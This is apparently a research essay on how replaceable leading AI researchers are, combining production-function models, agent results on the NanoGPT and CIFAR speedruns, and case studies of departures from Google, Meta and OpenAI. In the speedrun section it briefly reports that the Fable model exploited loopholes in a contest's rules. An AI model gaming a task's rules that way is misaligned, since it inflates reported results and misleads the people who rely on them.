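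The study doesn't measure how much the companies gained from hiring the professors. It also offers little evidence on how a departure affects a lab's next model. Start-up founders benefit from knowledge that takes years to acquire, and a fall in the number of start-ups could eventually mean fewer competitors for the labs that hired the founders' professors.

There seems to be no comparable study of researchers who move between frontier labs, which keep their research plans and most of their results secret.

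Pay offers to new graduates give a little evidence about what researchers can take to a new employer. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that in June 2025 some people who had just finished doctorates in AI were getting offers in the high six figures and even seven figures. Most new graduates have no established team to bring and know few of a rival's secrets, so the companies must expect much of what these people learned at university to be useful in a lab where they have never worked. Employers can be wrong about that, as the banks often were about star analysts.

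## Whether more people, more compute or AI can replace the best few

A lab without a star researcher can try to make up for her with several ordinary researchers, with more chips or with AI agents. Whether that works depends on how well one input to research can stand in for another. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much a firm gets from given amounts of each input. For AI research, the output is the speed of algorithmic progress, and the inputs are compute (K) and labour (L):

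speed of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The halves give the two inputs equal weight. The number ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits progress however much the lab has of the other.

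### Unlimited researchers on the same chips

Suppose ρ is −0.2, so σ is 0.83, and a lab starts with one unit of each input and a speed of 1. If it doubles its labour and keeps the same chips, its speed rises to 1.4. Ten times the labour gives 2.8, and a thousand times gives about 10. As labour grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks to zero, and the formula becomes:

maximum speed = (½)^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32

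So even an unlimited supply of researchers would speed up progress at most 32-fold. Davidson (2025) shows in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* how much this ceiling depends on ρ. The ceiling is about sixfold when ρ is −0.4, which is close to an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It rises to about a hundredfold at −0.15, and at zero there is no ceiling.

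Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but for AI research the formula has to cover changes of a thousandfold or more. In their estimates, economists also count workers without considering how clever they are. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

Greenblatt's reply to Davidson raises a more basic problem, which is that the ceiling depends on where the calculation starts. If the world's only AI researcher were one slow man, the same formula would imply that billions of geniuses could work only a few times faster than him. The formula is symmetrical, so if labs had an abacus instead of chips, it would also imply that modern chips could barely help them. To use the ceiling, one has to know whether labs are now short of labour or of compute, which the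 formula doesn't show.

Losing a few researchers is a much smaller change, so the formula is safer to use here. With ρ at −0.2, a lab that loses a tenth of its labour slows down by about 5%, because it still has all its chips.

### Four labs and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. They measured how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

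Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. If the two have equal weights, doubling the staff would then speed up progress by 47%. Their second version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

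The estimates differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls tenfold, wages stay the same, and the largest training runs grow thirtyfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that size costs three times as much. Labs also spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first version, which uses the price of compute, they bought much more of it as it became cheaper, as firms do when they can use it in place of labor. The second version uses the cost of a large experiment. Labs spent more on these experiments even as they became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

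The second version fits better with how researchers describe their work, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Davidson also objects to the second version. The number of near-frontier experiments that the world's compute allows has fallen over the past ten years, and he argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if such experiments were the real limit.

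Both versions also treat all employees as equally good. They are about whether a lab can replace chips with people, so a star may be hard to replace in either case.

### More work or better choices

A star researcher can add to a lab's output in two ways. She may do more work than other people, for example by writing code faster, which has the same effect as more labour. Or she may choose better experiments, so that the lab learns more from each chip, which has the same effect as more compute. *You can't skip exploration* similarly distinguishes doing more experiments from exploring better.

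Suppose a lab with balanced inputs makes 100 units of progress a year, and ρ is −0.2. One recruit does enough work to add 10% to the lab's total labour. Another does an ordinary amount of work but improves the choice of experiments enough to have the same effect as adding 10% more compute. Either recruit alone would raise the lab's progress to 104.9 units. Now suppose AI agents multiply the lab's original labour by ten while its compute stays the same. Without either recruit, the lab would make 277 units. The table shows how much each recruit would add to that.

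| Recruit | Balanced lab | Ten times the labour, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Does more work | +4.9 units | +1.1 units |
| Chooses better experiments | +4.9 units | +16.6 units |

The first recruit does as much work as before, but the lab now has plenty of labour. The second improves the lab's use of chips, which have become the scarce input, so her contribution more than triples. Epoch AI's example of a lab that can run only ten large experiments at a time is an extreme case of this.

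A lab that is short of compute because it is poor gains less from her better choices in absolute terms. With the original staff and a tenth of the chips, the lab produces only 28 units. Her choices then add 6.0% instead of 4.9%, but that is only 1.7 units.

These results assume that labour and compute are complements. If σ were 2.58, multiplying the labour by ten would reduce the second recruit's contribution from 4.9% of the lab's progress to 1.9%, because the lab could use the extra labour to make up for its shortage of chips. A 10% improvement across a whole lab is also a lot to expect from one person. If she chose only the experiments that used a twentieth of the lab's compute, and improved those by 10%, the gain would be equivalent to 0.5% more chips.

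In principle, a lab can replace a researcher who is good at choosing what to work on by buying more chips. For OpenAI, 10% more compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 174,000 H100 equivalents, more than a quarter of SpaceXAI's total use. Replacing a researcher who gets an exceptional amount of work done would take a tenth of the staff or, increasingly, an AI coding agent.

### The slow company

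Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine three companies with the same total compute, 10 million chip-years, but very different amounts and quality of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a frontier lab | Usual mix at a frontier lab | World's 100 best |
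| Chips (H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical lab whose AI researchers are as good as the best people and think 50 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. They argue that, if so, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks better labour would hardly help today's labs has to explain why much worse labour would hurt them so badly.

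One possible explanation is that people can't start and finish a project in a week, however many chips they have. Another is that labs have already balanced their spending between labour and compute, so losing most of either would hurt them far more than adding more would help. Similarly, a farmer who loses almost all his water loses most of his wheat, but a hundred times the usual amount of water wouldn't help much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that labs are in this position, because the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without an obvious point at which labour or compute stopped mattering.

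The objection most relevant to star researchers is about staff quality. SlowCorp has nobody above the median, while AutomatedCorp has only top people. If a lab's good ideas come from a few people, losing them would be disastrous, but raising everyone else to their level might add little because the lab already has those few. Anyone who believes this should expect SlowCorp to do terribly and AutomatedCorp to gain mostly from its speed and size. Greenblatt and Lifland mention this asymmetry and say they accepted it to keep the example within the range of human ability.

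In the comments below *Slow corporations*, one person objected that the real limit is the number of near-frontier experiments, which did not grow along with compute. They argued that no number of experiments on models as small as GPT-2 (2019) would have led to reasoning models, because such models are too weak to learn to reason. The reply was that a lab with abundant labour could aim for a somewhat smaller model and run many experiments near that size. The lab would give up some scale but might gain more from better methods.

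The three companies differ in time, numbers and quality, so the example can't show how much quality alone matters. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers that comes closer to isolating quality. Their median estimate was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its employees were as good as its best one rather than its median one. But this is a guess about labs staffed entirely at one level or the other, and a lab that loses one star researcher is far from both.

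### Taste in forecasting models

People who forecast when AI will automate AI research have to quantify research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) treats it separately from coding. In this model, automated coding lets a lab set up experiments faster, but it helps less and less as experiments use up the available compute. Better taste raises the value of each experiment, so the fastest scenarios depend mainly on improvements in AI's taste. AI in the model makes all human researchers obsolete when its taste matches that of the top human researcher.

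In the model, the top researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste and is three standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. At that rate, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste (3.7³). A survey of 12 people roughly supports a constant multiplier between the median and the top researcher, but nobody has measured taste beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that only some of their model's values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

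The model averages taste over the staff, and that choice matters as much as the 3.7. If three people in a lab of 1,000 have 3.7 times the median taste and everyone else is at the median, they raise the average by only 0.8%. If one of those three chose every experiment, the lab's taste would be 3.7 times the median. So under the same assumption about ability, the best few researchers can be almost irrelevant or decisive, depending on how much of the lab's compute they direct.

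AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, also treats coding and taste separately. Its *Takeoff Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" by its ability to carry out experiments, not to think of them or prioritise them. But the *Timelines Forecast* guesses that the first superhuman coder will have at least the taste of a median researcher at a frontier lab. If that is right, AI will start to replace ordinary researchers' judgement at about the same time as their coding, and only people with better taste will still have an advantage.

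### Apples within reach

AI agents already do some research without help, but they haven't replaced human researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how both can be true. Possible improvements to a method are like apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them, while an agent can reach only those in the lower part of the tree, a share λ (lambda) of the total. The share of apples left after spending x_H on humans and x_A on agents is:

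apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

r_H and r_A are the numbers of apples that humans and agents find per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and pick five times as fast as humans for the same money (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.2 per million dollars). If a lab spends $3 million on agents alone, they pick 57% of the apples, while humans would have picked 45%. Another $3 million brings the agents' total to just under 60%, but humans would have picked 70%. Running an agent twice doesn't double the result, because the second run mostly looks for apples the first already picked.

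In this model, progress jumps with each new generation of agents, then slows to the pace humans can manage. The lab should use agents first and then pay people to look for what the agents missed. Cunningham and Shetty think most of the remaining improvements to the main training run are hard to reach, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do better at tasks such as writing prompts, where a lab can test ideas cheaply.

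The model has only one kind of human, but a second is easy to add. Suppose most researchers can reach 70% of the apples and a few stars can reach them all. Agents that reach 60% then take over most of what ordinary researchers do, and agents that reach 70% take over all of it. Only the stars can pick the top 30%, so the lab depends on them more than before, until agents can reach those apples too.

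### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of humans and agents working on the same research problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the first 77 record-setting runs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas together contributed a speedup of about 21-fold. But the contest also produced much deeper ideas, such as Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights that Moonshot later used to train Kimi K2.

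By METR's count, ten of the contest's 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup. Arriving early may explain part of this concentration. Before the nineteenth record, a 1% improvement took about $200 of labour, mostly because contestants could borrow known techniques, and afterwards it took about $2,500. Two prolific contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But the contest's model trains in two minutes, so this may not hold for frontier models.

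Agents contributed to four of the 77 records. METR rated all four ideas as shallow to moderate but found them much like those behind recent human records, so these four cases can't show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. An agent also noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that humans had missed for months.

In July 2026 METR compared the cost of human and agent progress by letting six AI models spend up to $10,000 each, starting from the 78th record. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a human would achieve the same improvement, and the agent is better value only below that budget. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the best agent, using Anthropic's Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. These estimates are rough because nobody recorded how long contributors had worked. If a 1% improvement takes $10,000 of human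 labour rather than the assumed $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $14,400.

Agents make more progress when humans have left more improvements for them to find. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents working on another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. In two weeks and about 10,000 runs, they cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August, tested 18 newer models on the same kind of machine, without internet access. They started from an ordinary baseline of 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the record.

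This experiment is also evidence about taste, because the models had the same chips and mostly found the same ideas. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only 8%. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 8% of the gap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad result, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. The stronger ones got further with the same compute by repeating borderline experiments and returning to old failures after other parts of the method had changed.

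No model in the August experiment invented a fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable beat the human record for training an image classifier by 7.6% with a technique not used in the earlier solution, although it also exploited loopholes in the rules. These results come from an older generation of AI, since Fable 5.2 is almost ten months of progress ahead of Fable 5 on the ECI.

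### How much research AI does inside labs

Labs' own accounts suggest AI has greatly increased how much work each researcher can do. Anthropic's staff said in an April 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as productive on average, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The same forecast estimates a twofold speedup in coding and cites Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7-fold for AI research labour. In a wider survey of 349 technical workers, METR found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times.

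People are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and counting code doesn't give a definite answer either. Anthropic says its contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that each researcher is more than twice as productive. The productivity gain is much less than eightfold because people write more code when it takes less effort, including code that wasn't worth writing before.

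If compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by less than labour productivity does. With ρ at −0.2, doubling labour makes progress 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes progress 1.9 times as fast. That would still be far more than almost any single researcher could add through hard work alone.

AI seems to be replacing junior researchers' work first. METR reports that four of the 18 people Anthropic asked about its Mythos Preview model thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improving the software around it. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that an AI model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least below the frontier. According to a joint statement that Clark reproduces, the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

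### Directing agents or competing with them

If AI supplies cheap labour but not judgement, the best researchers become more valuable. In the earlier example, ten times as much labour raised a good chooser's contribution from 4.9 units to 16.6. A good chooser can also try more of her own ideas, because she no longer has to explain each one to a colleague and wait for the code. A lab might then need fewer people and depend more on those it keeps.

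The opposite happens if AI develops taste of its own, because the lab then needs to pay a person only for how much better her choices are than the AI's. If Fable's successors chose experiments almost as well as she does, so that her choices were worth only as much as 2% more compute, instead of 10%, she would add 3.4 units to the lab with ten times the labour, which is less than she added before it had any agents. She would add as much as before if her advantage were about 3%, so AI would have to close roughly 70% of the gap between her and the next-best person before it made her less valuable than she was.

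How close AI is to that point depends on the kind of choice. AI has overtaken the best experts on the *TasteVal* tasks, where the problem was already set and a score showed whether an experiment had worked. It is worse at judging research plans before anyone has tried them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time.

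The human figure is high partly because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher was confident and gave clearly different scores. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another just 53% of the time, barely above chance. So a model that disagrees with an expert about a proposal may not have worse taste. The benchmark also doesn't test which proposals would have succeeded, and its raters had between six months and four years of experience, so it can't show how far AI is from the best researchers.

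A lab can train AI on its own records of which experiments worked, and the lab with the most compute can collect the most records. If a model learned good research taste from them, a lab with enough chips could run thousands of copies, while a top researcher can read only so many results in a day. The lab would also keep the model's judgement when staff left, so it would depend less on its best researchers and more on its compute. But if the first lab to automate taste kept the model to itself, it could gain a lead that rivals couldn't close by hiring its staff.

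## What happened to labs that lost or bought leading researchers

Since 2024, several frontier labs have lost or hired researchers famous enough to make the news. Comparing the models those labs released before and after these moves gives a rough test of the researchers' importance, because each lab's chips, managers and rivals were changing at the same time. Google's case is the most useful. Six prominent researchers left the company within about seven weeks in the summer of 2026, and it released four models that autumn.

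### Google before Gemini 4

Google was already behind when they left. *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that a new Gemini model had put Google ahead in the autumn of 2025, but that OpenAI and Anthropic had since overtaken it. In May 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the next major model would come in June. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that this model, probably Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out, and that poor morale at Google DeepMind contributed to the delay.

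*Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced in the same week in June that they were leaving Google, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. Shazeer, who wrote the Transformer paper with seven others, co-led Gemini. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. Google had lost Shazeer once before, when he left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. He returned in 2024 and stayed for less than two years. Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring him back, according to The Wall Street Journal.

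Four more people left on August 5 to found a company called Discovery Loop. One was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had co-founded the Google Brain research team and led the development of Google's AI chips. Sanjay Ghemawat had worked with Dean on the software that lets thousands of Google's machines work as one. Quoc Le had also co-founded Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals was a co-lead of Gemini. Constantin (2026), in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, points out that Google had lost both of Gemini's co-technical leads, Dean and Vinyals, on a single day. Demis Hassabis also stopped running Google DeepMind day to day on that date, though he stayed as its chair and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over.

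Alphabet's share price fell by more than 4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). For a company worth several trillion dollars, that is over $100 billion, far more than any lab has offered a group of researchers. But investors were also reacting to Hassabis's change of job, and may have taken the news as a sign that Gemini was doing worse than they had thought.

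Problems at Google may have caused some of the departures. Shazeer left in the month when Google missed its release date, so his departure may have contributed to the delay, or he may have left because the model was going badly. The order of events is a little clearer for Dean. He began to think seriously about a new company only about five weeks before he left, so his departure can't explain why Google had no new model in June. Observers disagree about his motives. In The Week's press round-up, *Google* (2026), Cade Metz of The New York Times attributes Dean's move to venture funding and the chance to run his own company. If that is right, Dean's departure had little to do with the state of Gemini, which makes it a better test of how losing a leading researcher affects a lab.

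### Gemini 4 after the departures

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, eight weeks after Dean and the others left. It tied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That was 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous large model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon followed four weeks later and took first place on the index with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

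Google held first place for 12 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), and it scored 65. On November 18, Google was third with a score of 61 for Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks.

Some of these scores come from different versions of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests on September 4, September 7 and October 27. The last change, to version 5, added tests of coding and scientific research and removed three older benchmarks. The table compares only scores from the two latest versions.

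| Model | Announced or tested (2026) | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | By September 30 | 58 | 58 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | September 30 | 53 | 50 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | October 12 | 56 | 50 or less |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | October 12 | – | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 28 | – | 59 |
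| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9 | – | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | November 18 | – | 61 |

Argon went from level with GPT-6 Astra to seven points behind it, though neither model changed. Google's gain from Argon to Carbon was nine points on version 5, but comparing Argon's 53 in September with Carbon's 59 in October gives a gain of only six. Scores also change slightly within a version. Carbon's had risen from 59 to 60 by the time Neon came out.

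Carbon led only briefly and was only one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. It came first in four of the index's nine tests, mostly in knowledge and science, but did not lead in coding. Still, Google had closed a large gap without the people who had been running the technical side of Gemini.

### Why this is a weak test

Most of the work on Argon must have come before August 5. A big training run takes months, and Google's head of Gemini products told Axios that employees had used Argon in the "recent weeks" before its release. So Dean and Vinyals probably influenced Argon's design, and perhaps Carbon's. Shazeer left more than three months before Argon's release, but a lab usually settles a model's main features earlier than that.

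The change of leadership was also smaller than it looked. SiliconANGLE reports that Kavukcuoglu was already leading the development of Gemini 4 when the others left. If so, the person with the most control over the model stayed, and the departures are a test of how a lab does when it loses senior people but keeps its main decision-maker.

If losing the six researchers had slowed Google's progress by 20% from August 5, its ECI score would have been 0.4 points lower when Argon came out and 0.8 points lower when Neon did, assuming the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. Even at half speed, Google would have lost only two points by November. All of these losses are well within the ECI's margin of error. A 20% slowdown would take about a year to lower Google's score by three points, and even then it would be hard to say how well Google would have done without the slowdown.

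Google was able to finish and release models near the frontier without the six researchers, which counts against the idea that a lab collapses when its most famous people leave. The six may still have been hard to replace.

Google also kept much of what Dean and Ghemawat had built. The chips that Dean helped develop still power its language models, and colleagues can run the systems that the two men designed. Both deserve a great deal of credit for Google's position, but mostly for work that is still useful now that they are gone. Google lost their future ideas, and the effect of that loss would appear in later models.

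Other changes could have hidden any harm from losing researchers. Google was planning to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted by The Week, and more computing power could have made up for weaker decisions. Argon also came almost a year after Google's last flagship generation, so an unusually large amount of work had gone into it. The reorganisation itself may have helped, either because the new management concentrated on products or because other researchers got a chance to try their own ideas, as newcomers did in biology after a star scientist died.

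It is too early to tell what Google's rivals gained. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three months after Shazeer left Google, so he can't have contributed much to it. He might have contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, but OpenAI had made many other changes by then. Jumper is best known for predicting the shapes of proteins, and if he does similar work at Anthropic, it may never affect the company's score on a general index. Alphabet has limited its losses to Discovery Loop by investing in the start-up and supplying it with cloud computing. Discovery Loop plans to start by automating machine-learning research, so it could as easily become a supplier to Google as a competitor.

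### Meta's attempt to buy a lead

After years of losing its own researchers, Meta tried hiring them from other labs. Business Insider found in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the 2023 paper on Llama, Meta's first well-known language model, had left the company. Several had gone to Mistral, a French competitor that two of them helped found.

Meta's models had fallen behind by then. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta delayed the largest version. The researchers who left Meta to help found Mistral had gone two years earlier, and in July 2024 Meta had released Llama 3.1, which was close to the best models of the time. If their departure caused the decline, the effect took longer to appear than a lead usually lasts.

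In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. As part of the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run the new Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg's memo announcing the labs named 11 recruits, most of them from OpenAI. Others followed, many on offers far above what their colleagues earned.

The largest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Meta had offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous, and said the value of any package would depend on its share price. Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta in October. The terms he accepted are not public, so the $1.5 billion is only a disputed estimate of what Meta might have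 paid him.

Andrew Tulloch stayed at Meta for less than a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported on September 9 that he was leaving and had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new models and AI assistant, Muse. He may have waited because he or Meta thought that leaving earlier would hurt the launch, or for reasons of courtesy or pay. If his work mattered most before the launch, Meta may have got much of what it paid for, but it will have to make its next models without him.

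### How good the Muse models are

Meta released its first Muse model in about April 2026, about nine months after setting up the new lab, and had released four versions of Muse Spark by September. The fourth, Muse Spark 1.3, was then available only to Meta's partners. It scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, behind only two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). The leader, Claude Fable 5.1, had scored 66 on the same version of the index a day earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026).

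In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that the stronger version scored 56, three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below Claude Opus 5.5. That looked like a great success for a company that had been far behind 15 months earlier.

Two weeks later the index moved to version 5, and Meta's position looked much worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models on the new version, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 50, which implies that Muse Wonder Full scored 50 or less. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). That was 13 points behind GPT-6 Astra and 21 behind Claude Fable 5.2.

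So within a month, the same research team appeared to have almost caught up with the leaders and to be far behind them. Version 5 relies more on private tests, which developers can't prepare for as easily. Meta's models may have been fitted too closely to the older tests, or they may be weaker at the coding and science tasks that version 5 added. Muse Wonder Full still came first in one of the nine tests, on reasoning about long documents.

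Fable 5.2 also uses more computing power to answer. It costs $26.54 per task on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, compared with $6.95 for Muse Wonder. Prices include profit as well as computing costs, but Fable 5.2 costs nearly four times as much to run, so longer reasoning probably accounts for part of its score. That doesn't explain Meta's gap with OpenAI, because GPT-6 Astra cost about $6.25 per task but scored 13 points more than Muse Wonder.

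A difference in training resources doesn't easily explain the gap either. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using about 1.2 times as much compute as Meta. By the equation from the study of 809 models, that advantage would raise a score from 50% to only about 52%. The Chinese lab Moonshot probably had much less compute than Meta, but its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5, two points more than Muse Wonder.

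Meta hired exceptional researchers and bought many chips, but it still did not lead. The most natural explanation is that it lacked something that takes longer to build, such as good data, reliable training software or a team used to working together. That fits the evidence from Wall Street, where star analysts did worse after they changed banks. But Meta had been trying for only about 15 months, and it improved quickly in that time. A company that started with weak models could have made excellent use of its recruits and still be behind.

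It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the recruits, because Meta changed its managers, its data supplier and much of its computing infrastructure in the same period. It hired dozens of people together, so we can't tell from its results whether a few of them made most of the difference. If they did, journalists may not know who they were, because the largest reported offer need not have gone to the most valuable recruit.

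### OpenAI after 2024

OpenAI lost more of its leaders in 2024 than Google did in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, left in May, and John Schulman, another co-founder, left for Anthropic in August. In September, its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and its head of research, Bob McGrew, resigned on the same day.

Sutskever's departure from OpenAI is a better test than most because he had a reason to leave that had little to do with how well its models were doing. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned as CEO. Four months after Sutskever left, OpenAI released o1-preview, and the full version of o1 later ranked first on the ECI.

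As at Google, however, the people who left had helped make the models released afterwards. OpenAI's credits for o1 list Sutskever among about 20 "foundational contributors". He had worked on the approach that put the company back in the lead after he left, so looking only at release dates could make it seem that OpenAI benefited from losing its chief scientist.

Enough time has passed since then for a loss of new ideas to show up. GPT-4.5 was disappointing, but GPT-5 did well, and in November 2026 OpenAI's best model was still roughly level with Anthropic's. If the departures had slowed OpenAI by 20% from the end of 2024, it would have lost about five ECI points by then. So OpenAI could have suffered a serious loss and still be near the top, in which case it would have had a clear lead if everyone had stayed.

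OpenAI's position weakened, possibly because researchers resigned. No OpenAI model since GPT-4 has led the ECI for nearly as long. But in the same years, its rivals greatly increased their spending on compute and learned the methods that OpenAI had pioneered. Both changes would have shortened OpenAI's leads even if nobody had resigned.

OpenAI then lost more people to Meta in 2025, including at least five of the foundational contributors to o1. Jason Wei and Shengjia Zhao were among them, and Zhao became chief scientist of Meta's new lab. More than a year later OpenAI was well ahead of Meta, which suggests that the knowledge behind reasoning models was not the key to leading. But several other labs already had reasoning models when these researchers moved, so the knowledge they brought to Meta was no longer scarce. A rival that had hired the same people in early 2024 could have gained much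 more.

### Companies founded by people who left

A researcher who starts a company keeps her knowledge and judgement but leaves behind nearly all the chips, data and software. So if a few people can create a lead on their own, that should be easiest to see at new companies.

Anthropic is the best example of departing researchers building a leading lab. A group of OpenAI staff left to found it in 2020 and 2021, including Dario Amodei, the head of research, and the lead authors on OpenAI's GPT-3 and scaling laws papers. They had no large computers and no product. Five years later, Anthropic had the top-scoring model on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index. No established company had started with leaders who had more relevant experience.

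Anthropic took about three years to release a model that could compete with the best. In that time OpenAI built GPT-4, and losing the people who had led its previous big project had little effect on the model. The departures eventually gave OpenAI its strongest competitor, but Anthropic caught up only after raising billions of dollars, which investors gave it partly because of who its founders were.

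More recent start-ups with famous founders have had much less success in catching up. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and had raised about $3 billion by the following April. By the end of 2025, it had not released a model, and one of its co-founders, Daniel Gross, had left for Meta. Sutskever has said the company won't sell products before it reaches superintelligence, so the lack of releases doesn't show that its research has failed, but outsiders can't tell whether it is ahead of any other lab.

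Murati founded Thinking Machines in early 2025 with several former colleagues and raised $2 billion within months. Its first product, released that October, was a service for adapting other companies' open models. Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta the same month, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A small company depends heavily on each of its founders, and these founders could all get offers from companies with far more chips.

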